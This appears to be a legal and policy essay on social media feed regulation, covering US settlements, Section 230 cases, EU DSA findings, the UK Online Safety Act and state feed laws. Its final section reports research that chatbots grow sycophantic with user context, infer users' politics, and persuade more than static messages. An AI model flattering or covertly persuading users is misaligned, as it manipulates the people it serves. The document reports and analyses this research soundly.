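| For users under 18 | New Mexico order | Settlement with the states |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 90 hours a month | 2 hours a day unless a parent lifts it; 1 hour if rivals agree to similar terms |
| Night | No notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. | The same, and no access from midnight to 6 a.m. unless a parent lifts the block; 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. if rivals agree |
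| School hours | No notifications | No notifications |
| "Like" counts | Hidden unless a parent agrees | Hidden |
| Ranking | No change | Option of a feed that is not personalised |
| Autoplay | No change | Prompts that offer to turn it off |
| Infinite scroll | No change | No change |
| Supervision | Twice-yearly reports to the court | Independent auditor |

Meta must also interrupt teenagers after 15 minutes of continuous use, and again at 60 and 90 minutes of total use, with pauses that get longer and harder to ignore. If Meta records who leaves at each pause, it will have roughly the test for compulsive use that Kleinberg and colleagues suggested.

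In its settlement with the states, Meta agreed to an alternative to the ranked feed, so no judge had to decide whether the law allowed a court to order one. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing, and a company can agree to a change that it believes nobody could have forced on it. Haley Hinkle of the children's advocacy group Fairplay therefore read too much into the settlement when she told Bansal and Hendrix that, by seeking approval for these terms, Meta had admitted that law enforcers can regulate platform design.

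A non-personalised feed is also optional, and teenagers who have used a ranked feed for years may not choose it. Even if they do, the accounts they already follow will still reflect what the ranked feed recommended, as the X experiment suggests.

The auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems, raw data and internal documents, and can take concerns directly to a committee of attorneys general. If it finds a serious weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, pointed out that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. The settlement also provides for a research foundation, which could help inform the public if it gets good data and is free to publish.

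Another term forbids Meta to make false or misleading statements about its safety features. Most states' consumer laws already forbid that, but once a court has entered the order, the states can ask the court to enforce the ban without bringing a new lawsuit and proving every element again. That will give Meta a stronger reason to make sure its public claims match its own research, though it could also respond by claiming less.

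### Other settlements and a newer penalty

The agreement with the states did not affect claims by individuals and school districts. A Kentucky school district settled its case against social media companies for about $27 million. A second trial in Los Angeles ended in settlements on 2 November 2026.

Settlements like these show what companies will pay to avoid a verdict, but they don't establish that a product was defective or caused harm. A company may settle because it expects to lose, because a trial would make embarrassing documents public, or because a loss would encourage thousands of other plaintiffs. Each settlement also ends a case in which appeals courts might have resolved the legal questions.

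The largest penalty so far comes from a different New Mexico case. Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* reports that in September 2026 a jury found Meta had wilfully lied 26 times about subjects including data privacy, hate speech and misinformation. The following month, a judge ordered it to pay $25 billion for lies that it had "systematically broadcast", according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. If the maximum was again $5,000 per violation, this amounts to five million violations, so the judge can't simply have counted the lies. In the earlier case, the jury counted young people who would have stayed away with better information. Counting everyone a statement could have reached gives a far larger number, whatever the company knew. Legal experts told Knauth and Novak Jones (2026), in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico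 penalty slashed*, that Meta has a strong basis for seeking a reduction on appeal.

### Why no court has penalised a change in tastes or views

No court has yet held a social media company liable for changing what its users like or believe. The September verdict came closest in subject because it covered misinformation, but it penalised Meta for its statements about misinformation, not for any effect on people's beliefs.

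Negligence law doesn't suit such a claim, because a plaintiff has to show an injury. Depression and lost sleep count, but a new enthusiasm for horror films doesn't, and courts would be reluctant to treat a political opinion as an injury. A user who had become more conservative would also have to tell a jury that her new views were a harm, and few people would say that about views they sincerely hold.

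A state could describe political polarisation as a public nuisance, since it affects people who never use the platform. It would then have to prove that the platform's ranking had contributed substantially to polarisation, and the experiments so far don't provide that proof. The state would also be asking a judge to decide which political views were healthy, which would raise much greater free speech problems than limiting notifications does.

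Deception is the most promising legal claim, because the state doesn't have to prove that the change in users was harmful. Suppose a company tells users that its feed only reflects their interests, while its own experiments show that the feed changes their political opinions. A state could argue that the company's statement misleads users about something they care about, even if nobody can say whether the new opinions are better or worse.

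## Whether ranking is the company's own conduct or protected speech

Two defences can defeat a claim against a social media company even if it knew about the harm. Section 230 shields it from liability for what users post, while the First Amendment protects speech, which may include the company's choices about what to show people. Which defence applies to a ranked feed, if either does, depends on whether a court sees ranking as publishing other people's speech, as the company's own speech, or as conduct that isn't speech.

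### What Section 230 covers

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, after a New York court ruled against the online service Prodigy. A publisher was liable for defamatory statements it printed, while a distributor, such as a bookshop, was liable only if it knew about them. The court treated Prodigy as a publisher because it screened its users' messages, so a service that tried to remove offensive posts risked more liability than one that didn't.

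A company can use the defence only if it runs an online service, the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of some information, and someone else provided that information. The defence doesn't depend on what the company knew. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has read the law this way since 1997, as a judge noted in its decision in *M.P. v. Meta Platforms Inc* (2025). Most other federal appeals courts also interpret the protection broadly.

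Deception claims mostly avoid the problem, because what a company says about its product is its own speech. People who say the product itself harmed them have usually brought design claims, which are based on the product's features rather than other people's posts.

### Infinite scroll, notifications and the feed

In *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), judges of New York's Appellate Division, Fourth Department, disagreed about how to recognise a design claim. The case arose from the May 2022 shooting in Buffalo, New York, where a white teenager killed ten Black people at a supermarket. Survivors and relatives sued the platforms he had used. The majority asked whether the harm would have happened with different posts, and thought nobody could plausibly claim that an addiction to cooking tutorials or cat videos would have led the gunman to murder. The dissenting judges asked whether the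 companies could have made their products safer without reviewing, editing or withdrawing anyone's posts.

Mike Masnick makes a similar argument about compulsive use in Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026). He imagines an Instagram with all its current features but only videos of paint drying. He argues that nobody would be addicted to it, and concludes that the content causes the harm.

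| Feature | Could the company fix it without judging any post? | Would it do the same harm with dull posts? |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications at night | Yes, by not sending them | Partly, since a buzzing phone can wake someone whatever the message |
| Infinite scroll | Yes, by giving the page an end | No |
| Personalised feed | Sometimes, for example by switching to chronological order | No |

The paint-drying example shows that compulsive use needs interesting content, but that isn't enough for Section 230 to apply. Even the Fourth Circuit, which reads the law broadly, doesn't apply it just because the harm wouldn't have happened without publishing. It held that Section 230 didn't protect Amazon from a claim over a defective product, even though Amazon had published someone else's description of it. Asking what the company would have to change is a better guide to the law's purpose. A company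 that adds an end to its page treats every post alike, so the change gives it no reason to remove any.

The ruling on Snapchat's speed filter fits this approach. The court let the claim proceed because Snap had made the filter itself, and added that the plaintiffs couldn't have sued Snap over videos of friends speeding.

The feed is the hard case because its effect depends on what it shows. If a girl complains that a ranked feed kept her awake, the company could give her a chronological one without judging any posts. If she complains that the same feed filled up with diet videos, the company would have to show her fewer of them, which is a decision about content. Section 230 could bar even the first complaint, because choosing the order of posts is part of a publisher's job.

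Courts have differed on which platform features are open to legal challenge. In the federal cases against Meta and its rivals, the trial judge let most claims continue but called Section 230 "a fairly significant limitation" and barred some claims about features she thought involved publishing. The New Mexico judge restricted notifications but left infinite scroll and ranking alone. In April 2026, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court unanimously let the state's attorney general sue Meta over features that allegedly addict children to Instagram. It was the first state high court to consider the question, according to CP24's *Meta must face youth addiction lawsuit by Massachusetts, court rules* (2026). The court reasoned that the alleged harm came from the platform's design, not from the content it published, according to Mealey's' *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In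 Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026). The court did not decide whether Instagram had harmed anyone. The following month, a lower court applied the ruling to TikTok, according to Bloomberg Government's *TikTok Ruled Not Immune From Massachusetts’ Addiction Claims* (2026).

The law professor Eric Goldman, in *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn’t Need to Repeal Section 230*, complains that the Massachusetts court severely limited Section 230's reach in the state, or perhaps eliminated it. "Eliminated" seems too strong, because claims based on the content of posts are still barred. But he has a good argument against the distinction between design and content. A social media service consists of other people's posts, and its "design" is largely a set of decisions about how to present them. This is true of ranking and, to a lesser extent, of infinite scroll, but it's hard to say the same of a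 decision to send notifications at 2 a.m.

### Recommendations as the company's own speech

A plaintiff can also avoid Section 230 by arguing that the company, rather than a user, provided the information that caused the harm. This argument succeeded in the Third Circuit in *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc.* (2024). Nylah Anderson, who was ten, died after copying a "Blackout Challenge" video that TikTok had recommended on her For You page. The video encouraged viewers to choke themselves until they passed out. The court held that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 didn't protect it.

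The Third Circuit relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a Supreme Court decision from the previous month about state laws that restricted how platforms could moderate posts. The Supreme Court had said that a platform engages in its own expression when it selects and organises other people's posts. The Third Circuit reasoned that if a feed is the company's speech under the First Amendment, it must also be the company's speech under Section 230. It added that the answer might have been different if Nylah had found the video by searching for it.

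The decision is very broad. The Appellate Division objected that it would make platforms liable for every defamatory post their algorithms recommend, which is the kind of liability Congress passed the law to prevent. The exception for searches narrows the decision only a little, since people see most posts in feeds. Even *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning* (McBrien, 2024), which supports the outcome, criticizes the court's reasoning.

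The Fourth Circuit took the opposite view in February 2025. The daughter of Clementa Pinckney, one of nine people murdered by Dylann Roof at a Black church in Charleston in 2015, claimed Facebook's algorithm had helped radicalise Roof. The court held that sorting posts is part of publishing them. It compared Facebook to a newspaper editor who puts the stories most likely to sell the paper at the top of the front page. The comparison supports the court's reading of "publisher", but it doesn't show that feeds deserve special protection, since a newspaper is liable for what it prints. The court listed the emotional contagion experiment among the research on the harms of social media, but said only Congress could narrow the law.

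Judge Rushing, who dissented in part, suggested a narrower rule than the one in *Anderson*. She would have protected Facebook's choice of posts but not its "Groups You Should Join" feature, because no user wrote those words. The complaint cited the 64 per cent figure from Facebook's research on extremist groups. The majority replied that the complaint didn't allege that Roof had seen the feature or joined a group because of it, and left open whether Section 230 would cover it. Rushing's rule would still let a platform rank posts without becoming liable for each one, but it might also let a company avoid liability by putting the same group in the feed without a caption.

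The Supreme Court declined to hear the Charleston case in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Rejects Bid to Sue Meta Over Church Shooting* (2025). Goldman notes in *Section 230 Still Works in the Fourth Circuit (For Now)* that TikTok had abandoned its own appeal to that court. The same recommendation can therefore expose a company to a lawsuit in Pennsylvania but not in South Carolina.

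In *Anderson*, Judge Matey wrote separately that he would protect TikTok from liability for hosting the videos, but not for recommending them to children after it knew they could be harmful. The lawsuit alleged that TikTok knew that its algorithm was showing the challenge to children and that several had died. His approach would make internal evidence decisive in many more cases. It would also give companies a reason to remove any post that someone complained about, because a complaint might be enough to show that they knew the post could be harmful.

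### The First Amendment and feeds that follow the user

In *Moody*, the Supreme Court said it wasn't considering feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online", without applying any standards of the platform's own. That leaves open whether ranking based only on engagement is protected speech. If a feed only predicts what a user will click, it is harder to say what message the company is expressing.

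The Appellate Division thought platforms would win whether a feed is other people's speech, which Section 230 protects, or the company's own speech, which the First Amendment protects. The court called this a "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose" position.

This argument has two weaknesses. The First Amendment doesn't rule out all liability for a company's own speech; newspapers can lose libel cases, for example. (TikTok hadn't raised the First Amendment in *Anderson*.) The court also had to explain why the feeds in the Buffalo case weren't the kind the Supreme Court had set aside, which respond "solely" to what a user does. It pointed out that, according to the complaints, the companies had chosen material to maximise the gunman's engagement, so their algorithms weren't responding only to what he did. But a feed that maximises engagement shows each user whatever that user is likely to react to,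 which sounds very much like the kind of feed the Supreme Court had set aside.

Most feeds combine the two kinds of ranking. X predicts what users will do, but its staff choose the weight given to each prediction. YouTube demotes "borderline" videos by applying its own standard to their content. A court could protect that demotion as editorial judgement without protecting ranking based on predictions.

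A company that says its feed merely gives people what they want weakens its claim to be exercising editorial judgement. If it emphasises its judgement instead, it strengthens its First Amendment defence but, under *Anderson*, weakens its defence under Section 230.

### When a user harms someone else

Some claims fail before either defence is needed, because someone else's crime directly caused the injury. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub accused Twitter, Facebook and Google of aiding terrorism. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the companies. It reasoned that they knew Islamic State supporters used their platforms, but their algorithms treated the group's posts like any others, and general knowledge of misuse wasn't enough without a closer connection to the attack.

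*Taamneh* doesn't settle the cases about compulsive use. A company is liable for aiding someone's wrongdoing only if it knowingly gives substantial help. A negligence claim doesn't require that, and a teenager who can't stop scrolling isn't a third party misusing the product.

Even in a negligence claim, the harm has to be a foreseeable result of what the company did. The Fourth Circuit gave this as a second reason for dismissing the Charleston case, because the complaint lacked facts about how long Roof spent on Facebook or how his use of it led to the murders.

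New York's highest court ended the Buffalo lawsuits on 23 November 2026, ruling 4 to 3 that the gunman's actions were not a "natural and foreseeable consequence" of how the platforms were designed (Peltz, 2026, *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*). The dissenters pointed out that he had called himself an "addict" in his diary and written that his mental health had "seriously degraded". These statements are evidence that the apps harmed him, but much weaker evidence that anyone could have foreseen that he would commit murder.

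The ruling replaced the lower court's reasoning for Meta, Alphabet and Reddit. The highest court relied on Section 230 only for Discord, Amazon, Twitch and 4chan, because the complaints had never specified those services' addictive features. A footnote limited the ruling on foreseeability to cases where the features allegedly harmed the attacker and not the plaintiffs directly. In *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, Goldman (2026) suspects the footnote was needed to win Judge Caitlin Halligan's vote. Halligan agreed with the three dissenters that the plaintiffs had properly alleged an addictive design, and had "little doubt" that someone could connect a platform's design to young users' mental health. Four of the seven judges therefore seem open to a case like K.G.M.'s, although the court hasn't decided one.

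### The cost of waiting for an answer

Meta and TikTok asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court in San Francisco, to apply Section 230 before the cases against them went to trial. The court refused to hear the appeal in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), decided on 10 August. A defendant can appeal before trial if the law gives it a right not to be tried, because a trial would destroy that right. The court held that Section 230 gives companies only a defence to liability, which an appeals court can still enforce after a verdict. It did not say which features the defence covers. About 2,400 federal lawsuits could continue, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Allows Thousands of Social Media Suits Over User Addiction Claims* (2026).

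Meta settled with the states sixteen days later, so their case probably won't produce an answer. If a company can't appeal until after a trial, its research and emails may become public before an appeals court decides whether the law protected the company. Massachusetts let Meta appeal before trial, but Meta lost the appeal.

Cope (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that Meta can afford these lawsuits but smaller services can't, and that the smaller services will take down users' speech to avoid being sued. The worry is reasonable. Suppose a small forum is certain to win a lawsuit, but only after spending $1 million on a trial and an appeal. In America each side usually pays its own lawyers, so the forum would save money by settling for anything less than $1 million,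 or by deleting the discussions that attract lawsuits.

The ruling leaves small services some protection. A trial judge can still dismiss a weak case at the start and can let a company appeal early, though the judge in the social media cases refused when Meta asked. EPIC, a privacy group that had supported the plaintiffs, welcomed the ruling in *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026).

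Masnick's broader concern is that a legal theory aimed at Meta could be used against every forum, since they all have to put posts in some order, even if it's only newest first. A forum that sends no late-night notifications and has no research warning of harm should win a negligence case, because it had little reason to expect harm. But it may have to go through a trial to prove that, so courts need a rule they can apply early in a case.

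The Knight Institute's *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), a brief in the Buffalo case, proposes protecting recommendations unless the platform contributed to the illegality in some way beyond amplifying speech. Companies would remain liable for design and engineering decisions that cause harm and can be separated from publishing. This approach would protect most ranking but allow claims over notifications and probably infinite scroll.

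Such a rule would probably have protected Facebook's 2018 formula, despite its data scientists' clear warnings that it rewarded outrage. That is a real drawback, but the speech-based objection is strongest here. If a company could be sued because its feed made people angrier about politics, its safest response would be to show them less politics, including posts that expressed justified anger.

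## Duties to assess and reduce risk before harm is proved

A user can sue for negligence only after she has been hurt, and she has less evidence if the company never studied the danger. The European Union and the United Kingdom now require companies to look for risks of harm and reduce them, even if nobody has proved an injury. California and New York have taken the simpler approach of restricting personalised feeds for minors.

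An example with invented numbers shows how a duty to investigate changes a company's incentives. Suppose a company suspects that a feature harms some users. If it doesn't investigate, it expects to pay $20 million in damages, because few victims will be able to prove their cases. If it does investigate, it has an even chance of finding a serious problem and spending $100 million to fix it, and otherwise it pays nothing. Investigating therefore costs $50 million on average, $30 million more than not investigating. Now suppose the company could also be fined $600 million for failing to investigate. If the chance of that fine is above 5 per cent, investigating is cheaper on average.

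### The EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, a tenth of its population, according to the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026). These include Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and TikTok. Smaller platforms that minors can use must also protect those minors, unless the company is a small or micro enterprise (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*).

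Article 34 requires the largest platforms to assess "systemic risks" at least once a year and before they launch any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. In the final text published by the Council of the EU, the risks include "actual or foreseeable" negative effects on fundamental rights, elections, civic discourse, public health and minors, as well as serious harm to a person's physical or mental wellbeing. Companies must consider how their recommender systems contribute. They must also keep the supporting documents for at least three years and provide them on request to the European Commission, which enforces these duties.

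Because the law covers foreseeable effects, the Commission can act without showing that anyone has been harmed. In April 2024, TikTok launched an app in France and Spain called TikTok Lite, which gave people points for watching videos. The Commission opened proceedings within weeks because it suspected that TikTok had not properly assessed the risk of addiction before the launch. TikTok suspended the points scheme, and that August it made a binding commitment to withdraw it from the EU.

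Article 35 requires companies to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce the risks they have identified. These measures can include changing the recommender system. An American plaintiff has to connect a weak safeguard to her own injury, but under Article 35, relying on a safeguard that doesn't work can itself be a breach. TikTok's time-limit prompt for teenagers would be hard to call effective, because it barely reduced their use.

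Each company must also pay for a yearly independent audit of its compliance. The auditor can't have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and its fee can't depend on the result. If the verdict is not fully positive, the company has a month to say how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't.

Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one option for each recommender system that isn't based on profiling, such as a chronological feed. The profiled feed can remain the default, and a company can make the alternative inconvenient. In October 2025, after the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop switching users back to the profiled feed when they reopened its apps.

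Article 40 lets researchers approved by a national regulator request internal data to study systemic risks. A company can ask for changes to a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security, but it can't refuse just because the findings might be embarrassing. This is a clear improvement on the "independence by permission" of the 2020 election studies. But in October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get even public data, and in December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to such data.

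The maximum fine is 6 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would make its maximum fine about $11 billion. Meta's would be about $12 billion. The Commission can also fine a company up to 1 per cent of turnover for giving it incorrect or misleading information.

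### The cases against TikTok and Meta

The Commission opened its main investigation of TikTok on 19 February 2024, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok’s “addictive design” breaches the DSA*. It opened one into Meta on 16 May. Both have led to preliminary findings, which set out the Commission's accusations. The company can then inspect the evidence and reply. The table draws on the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) and *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), and on press reports of the November findings.

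| Findings | What the company allegedly failed to assess properly | Changes the Commission wants |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok, 6 February 2026, on addictive design | Harm from infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised ranking; minors' use at night; how often people open the app | Infinite scroll disabled over time; effective breaks, including at night; a different recommender |
| Meta, 10 July 2026, on addictive design | Harm from the same kinds of features; minors' use at night; how its tuning of reels and stories could lead to compulsive use | Autoplay and infinite scroll off by default; effective breaks; a recommender less oriented to engagement |
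| TikTok, 6 November 2026, on "rabbit holes" | Harm from repeatedly recommending similar videos about sadness, isolation or body image | Recommendations based on what users say they want |

The Commission complains that the companies disregarded information about use at night when they assessed the risk. That complaint can be right even though use at night doesn't prove compulsion. The claim that endless new videos put the brain into "autopilot mode" is vaguer. The Commission cites scientific research for it, but none of the experiments on leaving social media isolated the effect of infinite scroll.

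The Commission also found that people could easily dismiss both companies' time-management tools and that parental controls demanded too much time and skill from parents. Stokel-Walker reported that TikTok called the February findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction" of its platform. Meta can reply in writing to the July findings and has denied similar allegations in the American cases.

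The November case challenges ranking most directly. Commission officials told Martin (2026) that it was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations (*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). The investigators deliberately focused on videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as clips of what someone eats in a day. They argue that such videos become harmful through repetition, particularly for young or vulnerable people. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* names vulnerable adults as well as minors.

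The investigators obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They found that refreshing the feed helped only briefly and that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while. The results cover what the feed delivers but don't measure its effects on viewers. The officials keep their testing methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them, which also makes it hard for outsiders to check the results. TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

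Some evidence supports the remedy. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets by what users said they wanted to see, the selection became less angry. But a distressed teenager may say she wants sad videos, so a feed that follows stated wishes would still need some limit on repetition.

The Commission issued other findings in 2026, including one against Meta in April over children under 13 and one against TikTok in July over the protection of minors' accounts. It is still investigating whether Facebook and Instagram also create rabbit holes. In early December 2026, nearly three years after the first investigation began, all these findings were still preliminary.

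### Molly Russell and the Online Safety Act

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from north-west London, took her own life in November 2017. In the last six months of her life, she saved, liked or shared about 16,300 posts on Instagram. About 2,100 of them (13 per cent, or more than eleven a day) concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. She also used Pinterest, which emailed her suggestions of more images about depression.

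At the inquest in September 2022, coroner Andrew Walker concluded that she had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content. He found that this content had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way", and that algorithms had in some circumstances produced "binge periods" of material, some of which she hadn't asked for. A Pinterest executive admitted that the site had not been safe when she used it. Meta's representative defended some of the posts as safe for teenagers.

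An English inquest establishes how someone died and can't decide legal liability. The posts Molly saved or liked show what she engaged with, but not how much of it she saw because of the ranking, and her depression may have led her to look for such posts. The coroner's finding is consistent with this, since such material can make an existing illness worse. The finding doesn't show how often that happens to other children. But Parliament had an official finding about a particular child while it was debating what became the Online Safety Act.

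The Act, passed in 2023, requires services that children are likely to use to assess the risks they pose to children. The duty has no minimum size, unlike the EU's, which starts at 45 million users. The assessment has to cover algorithms and features that affect how much children use the service, and the Act gives autoplay as an example. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

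Since July 2025, Ofcom's code has also covered children's feeds. If a recommender poses a medium or high risk, the company should keep pornography and posts that are likely to promote suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of those feeds. It should make some other harmful material, such as violent content, less prominent. A company can use different measures if it can show that they meet the legal duty.

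This is more specific than Article 35 and easier to check, because Ofcom can open a test account for a 14-year-old and see what appears. It would have applied to many of the posts Molly saw. But it works mainly by classifying each post, so it does less about videos that are individually harmless, the subject of the EU's November case. It also doesn't require companies to stop using engagement to rank the remaining posts. *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the UK has since joined the countries that have introduced or plan age restrictions on social media.

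### California's and New York's laws on personalised feeds

California and New York both passed laws in 2024 that forbid companies to give minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. An addictive feed is, roughly, one that selects or ranks posts using information about the user or her device. A child can still search, or see posts in chronological order from accounts she follows. Giving a minor an addictive feed without consent breaks these laws regardless of what the company knew about harm.

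The California law at first covered only users a company actually knew were minors, which gave companies a reason not to find out users' ages. From January 2027, the law as passed requires a company to reasonably determine that a user is an adult before showing them such a feed. New York's ban takes effect 180 days after the attorney general finalises its rules, which she proposed in September 2025.

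A ban is quick to apply but indiscriminate, because it covers a feed of chess lessons as well as a feed of diet videos. The alternative may not be safer, since the chronological feeds in the 2020 election experiment contained more untrustworthy content.

NetChoice challenged the California law as a violation of free speech. In December 2024 a federal judge blocked the law's limits on notifications at night and during school hours but let its restriction on feeds stand. The Ninth Circuit mostly agreed in *NetChoice v. Bonta* in September 2025. It reasoned that whether a personalised feed expresses a company's own message depends on how the algorithm works, so NetChoice could not defeat the rule for every company at once. However, it ruled against a requirement to hide "like" counts from minors by default. Google, Meta and TikTok then brought their own lawsuits, in which a court can examine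 each feed separately.

The result was almost the reverse of the later order in New Mexico, which restricted notifications but not ranking. The Ninth Circuit's decision doesn't bind courts in New York.

### Companies that grade themselves

In its 2025 risk report, TikTok acknowledged that repeatedly watching similar videos, known as going down a rabbit hole, might harm wellbeing even when each video complied with its rules. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examined how TikTok scored this risk. The company rated rabbit holes together with extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges, as "Medium-High" risk before safeguards and "Medium" after them. The combined rating doesn't show how serious TikTok thought rabbit holes were, or whether they were worse for minors.

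TikTok's main safeguard is "dispersion", which is meant to break up runs of similar videos that its rules allow. As evidence for the lower rating, the company instead cited how many videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. If a girl's feed contains 100 videos about sadness and TikTok removes the 3 that break its rules, she can still see the other 97.

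TikTok seems to have had much better evidence, because it could compare users who had a safeguard with users who didn't. According to a Bloomberg report cited by Martin, the company had kept a control group of about 10 per cent of its users without changes designed to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who killed himself in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. That doesn't prove the changes would have saved him. But if companies have a duty to measure, they must also have a duty to end the experiment once there is good reason to think that the control group is in danger.

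A company can report a risk every year without reducing it. In a separate case about scam advertisements, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) says that Meta identified the risk in its first four annual reports, but that the risk remained largely unchanged over that period. The reports still made it difficult for Meta to claim that it hadn't known about the risk.

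The yearly audit is a check on this, but the company pays for it and can reject the recommendations if it gives reasons. The auditor in Meta's American settlement, by contrast, can report directly to the attorneys general. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) argues that the European Board for Digital Services, which publishes yearly reports on these risks, needs to examine companies' assessments critically and use research by academics and civil society groups. The Commission's November case suggests that such scrutiny works, but investigators took two and a half years to develop the tools for it.

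### What counts as a systemic risk

The DSA doesn't specify how many people must be affected, or how badly, before a risk is systemic. A small average effect, like the one in the deactivation experiments, can hide serious harm to a few people. A company could report the average and conclude that the risk was low, and Article 34 doesn't clearly require it to look for those few people.

The law is also unclear about compulsive use. Article 34 doesn't mention it, though the preamble refers to interfaces that may stimulate behavioural addictions. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) argues that the legal basis of the July findings against Meta is contestable and that the decision is better understood as strategic and symbolic. This criticism is strongest where the Commission specifies features to switch off, because Article 35 requires effective measures but lets companies choose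 them. It is weaker for the risk assessments, because under any reasonable reading of the law, a company that had data on children's late-night use should have considered that data.

*Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) argues for clear, binding design rules. In September 2026, the European Commission proposed some rules of this kind for minors in the KIDS Act, which would also cover chatbots. The act would ban designs likely to encourage compulsive use, including autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks. Platforms could no longer rely solely on engagement to recommend content to children. The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because a company could add a survey answer to the ranking score and give it almost no weight. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree to the proposal.

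Adults get much less protection than children. British ministers dropped a plan to make platforms address legal but harmful content for adults before the Online Safety Act passed, and the two American state laws cover only minors. The DSA covers risks to adults' mental health and to civic discourse, but a change in someone's taste in films fits neither category. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where they involve significant harm.

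Changes in political views are closer to the risks the DSA lists. If a feed made adults more conservative, as X's did in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, a company might have to assess this as an effect on civic discourse. But a regulator, like a court, would have to take a position on people's politics to call the effect negative. It could avoid that by requiring the largest platforms to test whether their ranking changes users' views and to publish the results, so that people could decide whether they still wanted the feed.

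## What assistants know about users and what their makers know about influence

Conversational assistants are AI systems that answer in dialogue, including general chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and companion chatbots that play a friend or partner. Like social media feeds, assistants adapt to each user, and their makers study the effects. OpenAI and Anthropic published their main findings themselves, while most of Meta's and TikTok's came out through leaks and lawsuits.

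### Four differences from a feed

| | Feed | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What it has on the user | What she watched, clicked and skipped | What she tells it, plus memories, files and connected apps |
| What it controls | Which existing posts she sees, and in what order | The wording of every answer |
| What trains it | Clicks, watch time, comments and the like | Users' ratings, paid raters and other AI models |
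| What it predicts | How likely she is to take each action on each post | Usually nothing about her later mood or beliefs, though its maker can add such a prediction |

If a user watches several divorce videos in a row at 2 a.m., a feed can estimate that she is likely to watch another. An assistant may have the letter she is drafting to her husband and her reasons for not sending it. Such disclosures are more direct than a viewing record, but also patchier. Someone who uses an assistant only to fix spreadsheets reveals much less about herself than she would in four years on TikTok.

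Assistants can also infer things that users haven't said. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot for two weeks and sent it an average of 90 queries each. Two models then guessed the students' political views from these conversations. 71 per cent of the students said GPT 4.1 Mini's guess was somewhat accurate, and 45 per cent said the same of Claude Sonnet 4's. A model that always guessed "liberal" might have done about as well as Claude, because 45 per cent of the students called themselves liberal or very liberal. Some companies can combine conversations with other data about a person. Google's Gemini can use a person's web search history, and Meta's AI app uses data from Facebook and Instagram.

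An assistant can answer an objection as soon as the user raises it, whereas a feed can show only what someone has posted. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a conversation with a model shifted political opinions 41 to 52 per cent more than a 200-word message written by AI.

A click on a social media feed mostly affects what that person sees next, whereas a thumbs-up for an assistant's answer can be used in training that changes the model for everyone. An assistant can also use memory to adapt its answers to one user.

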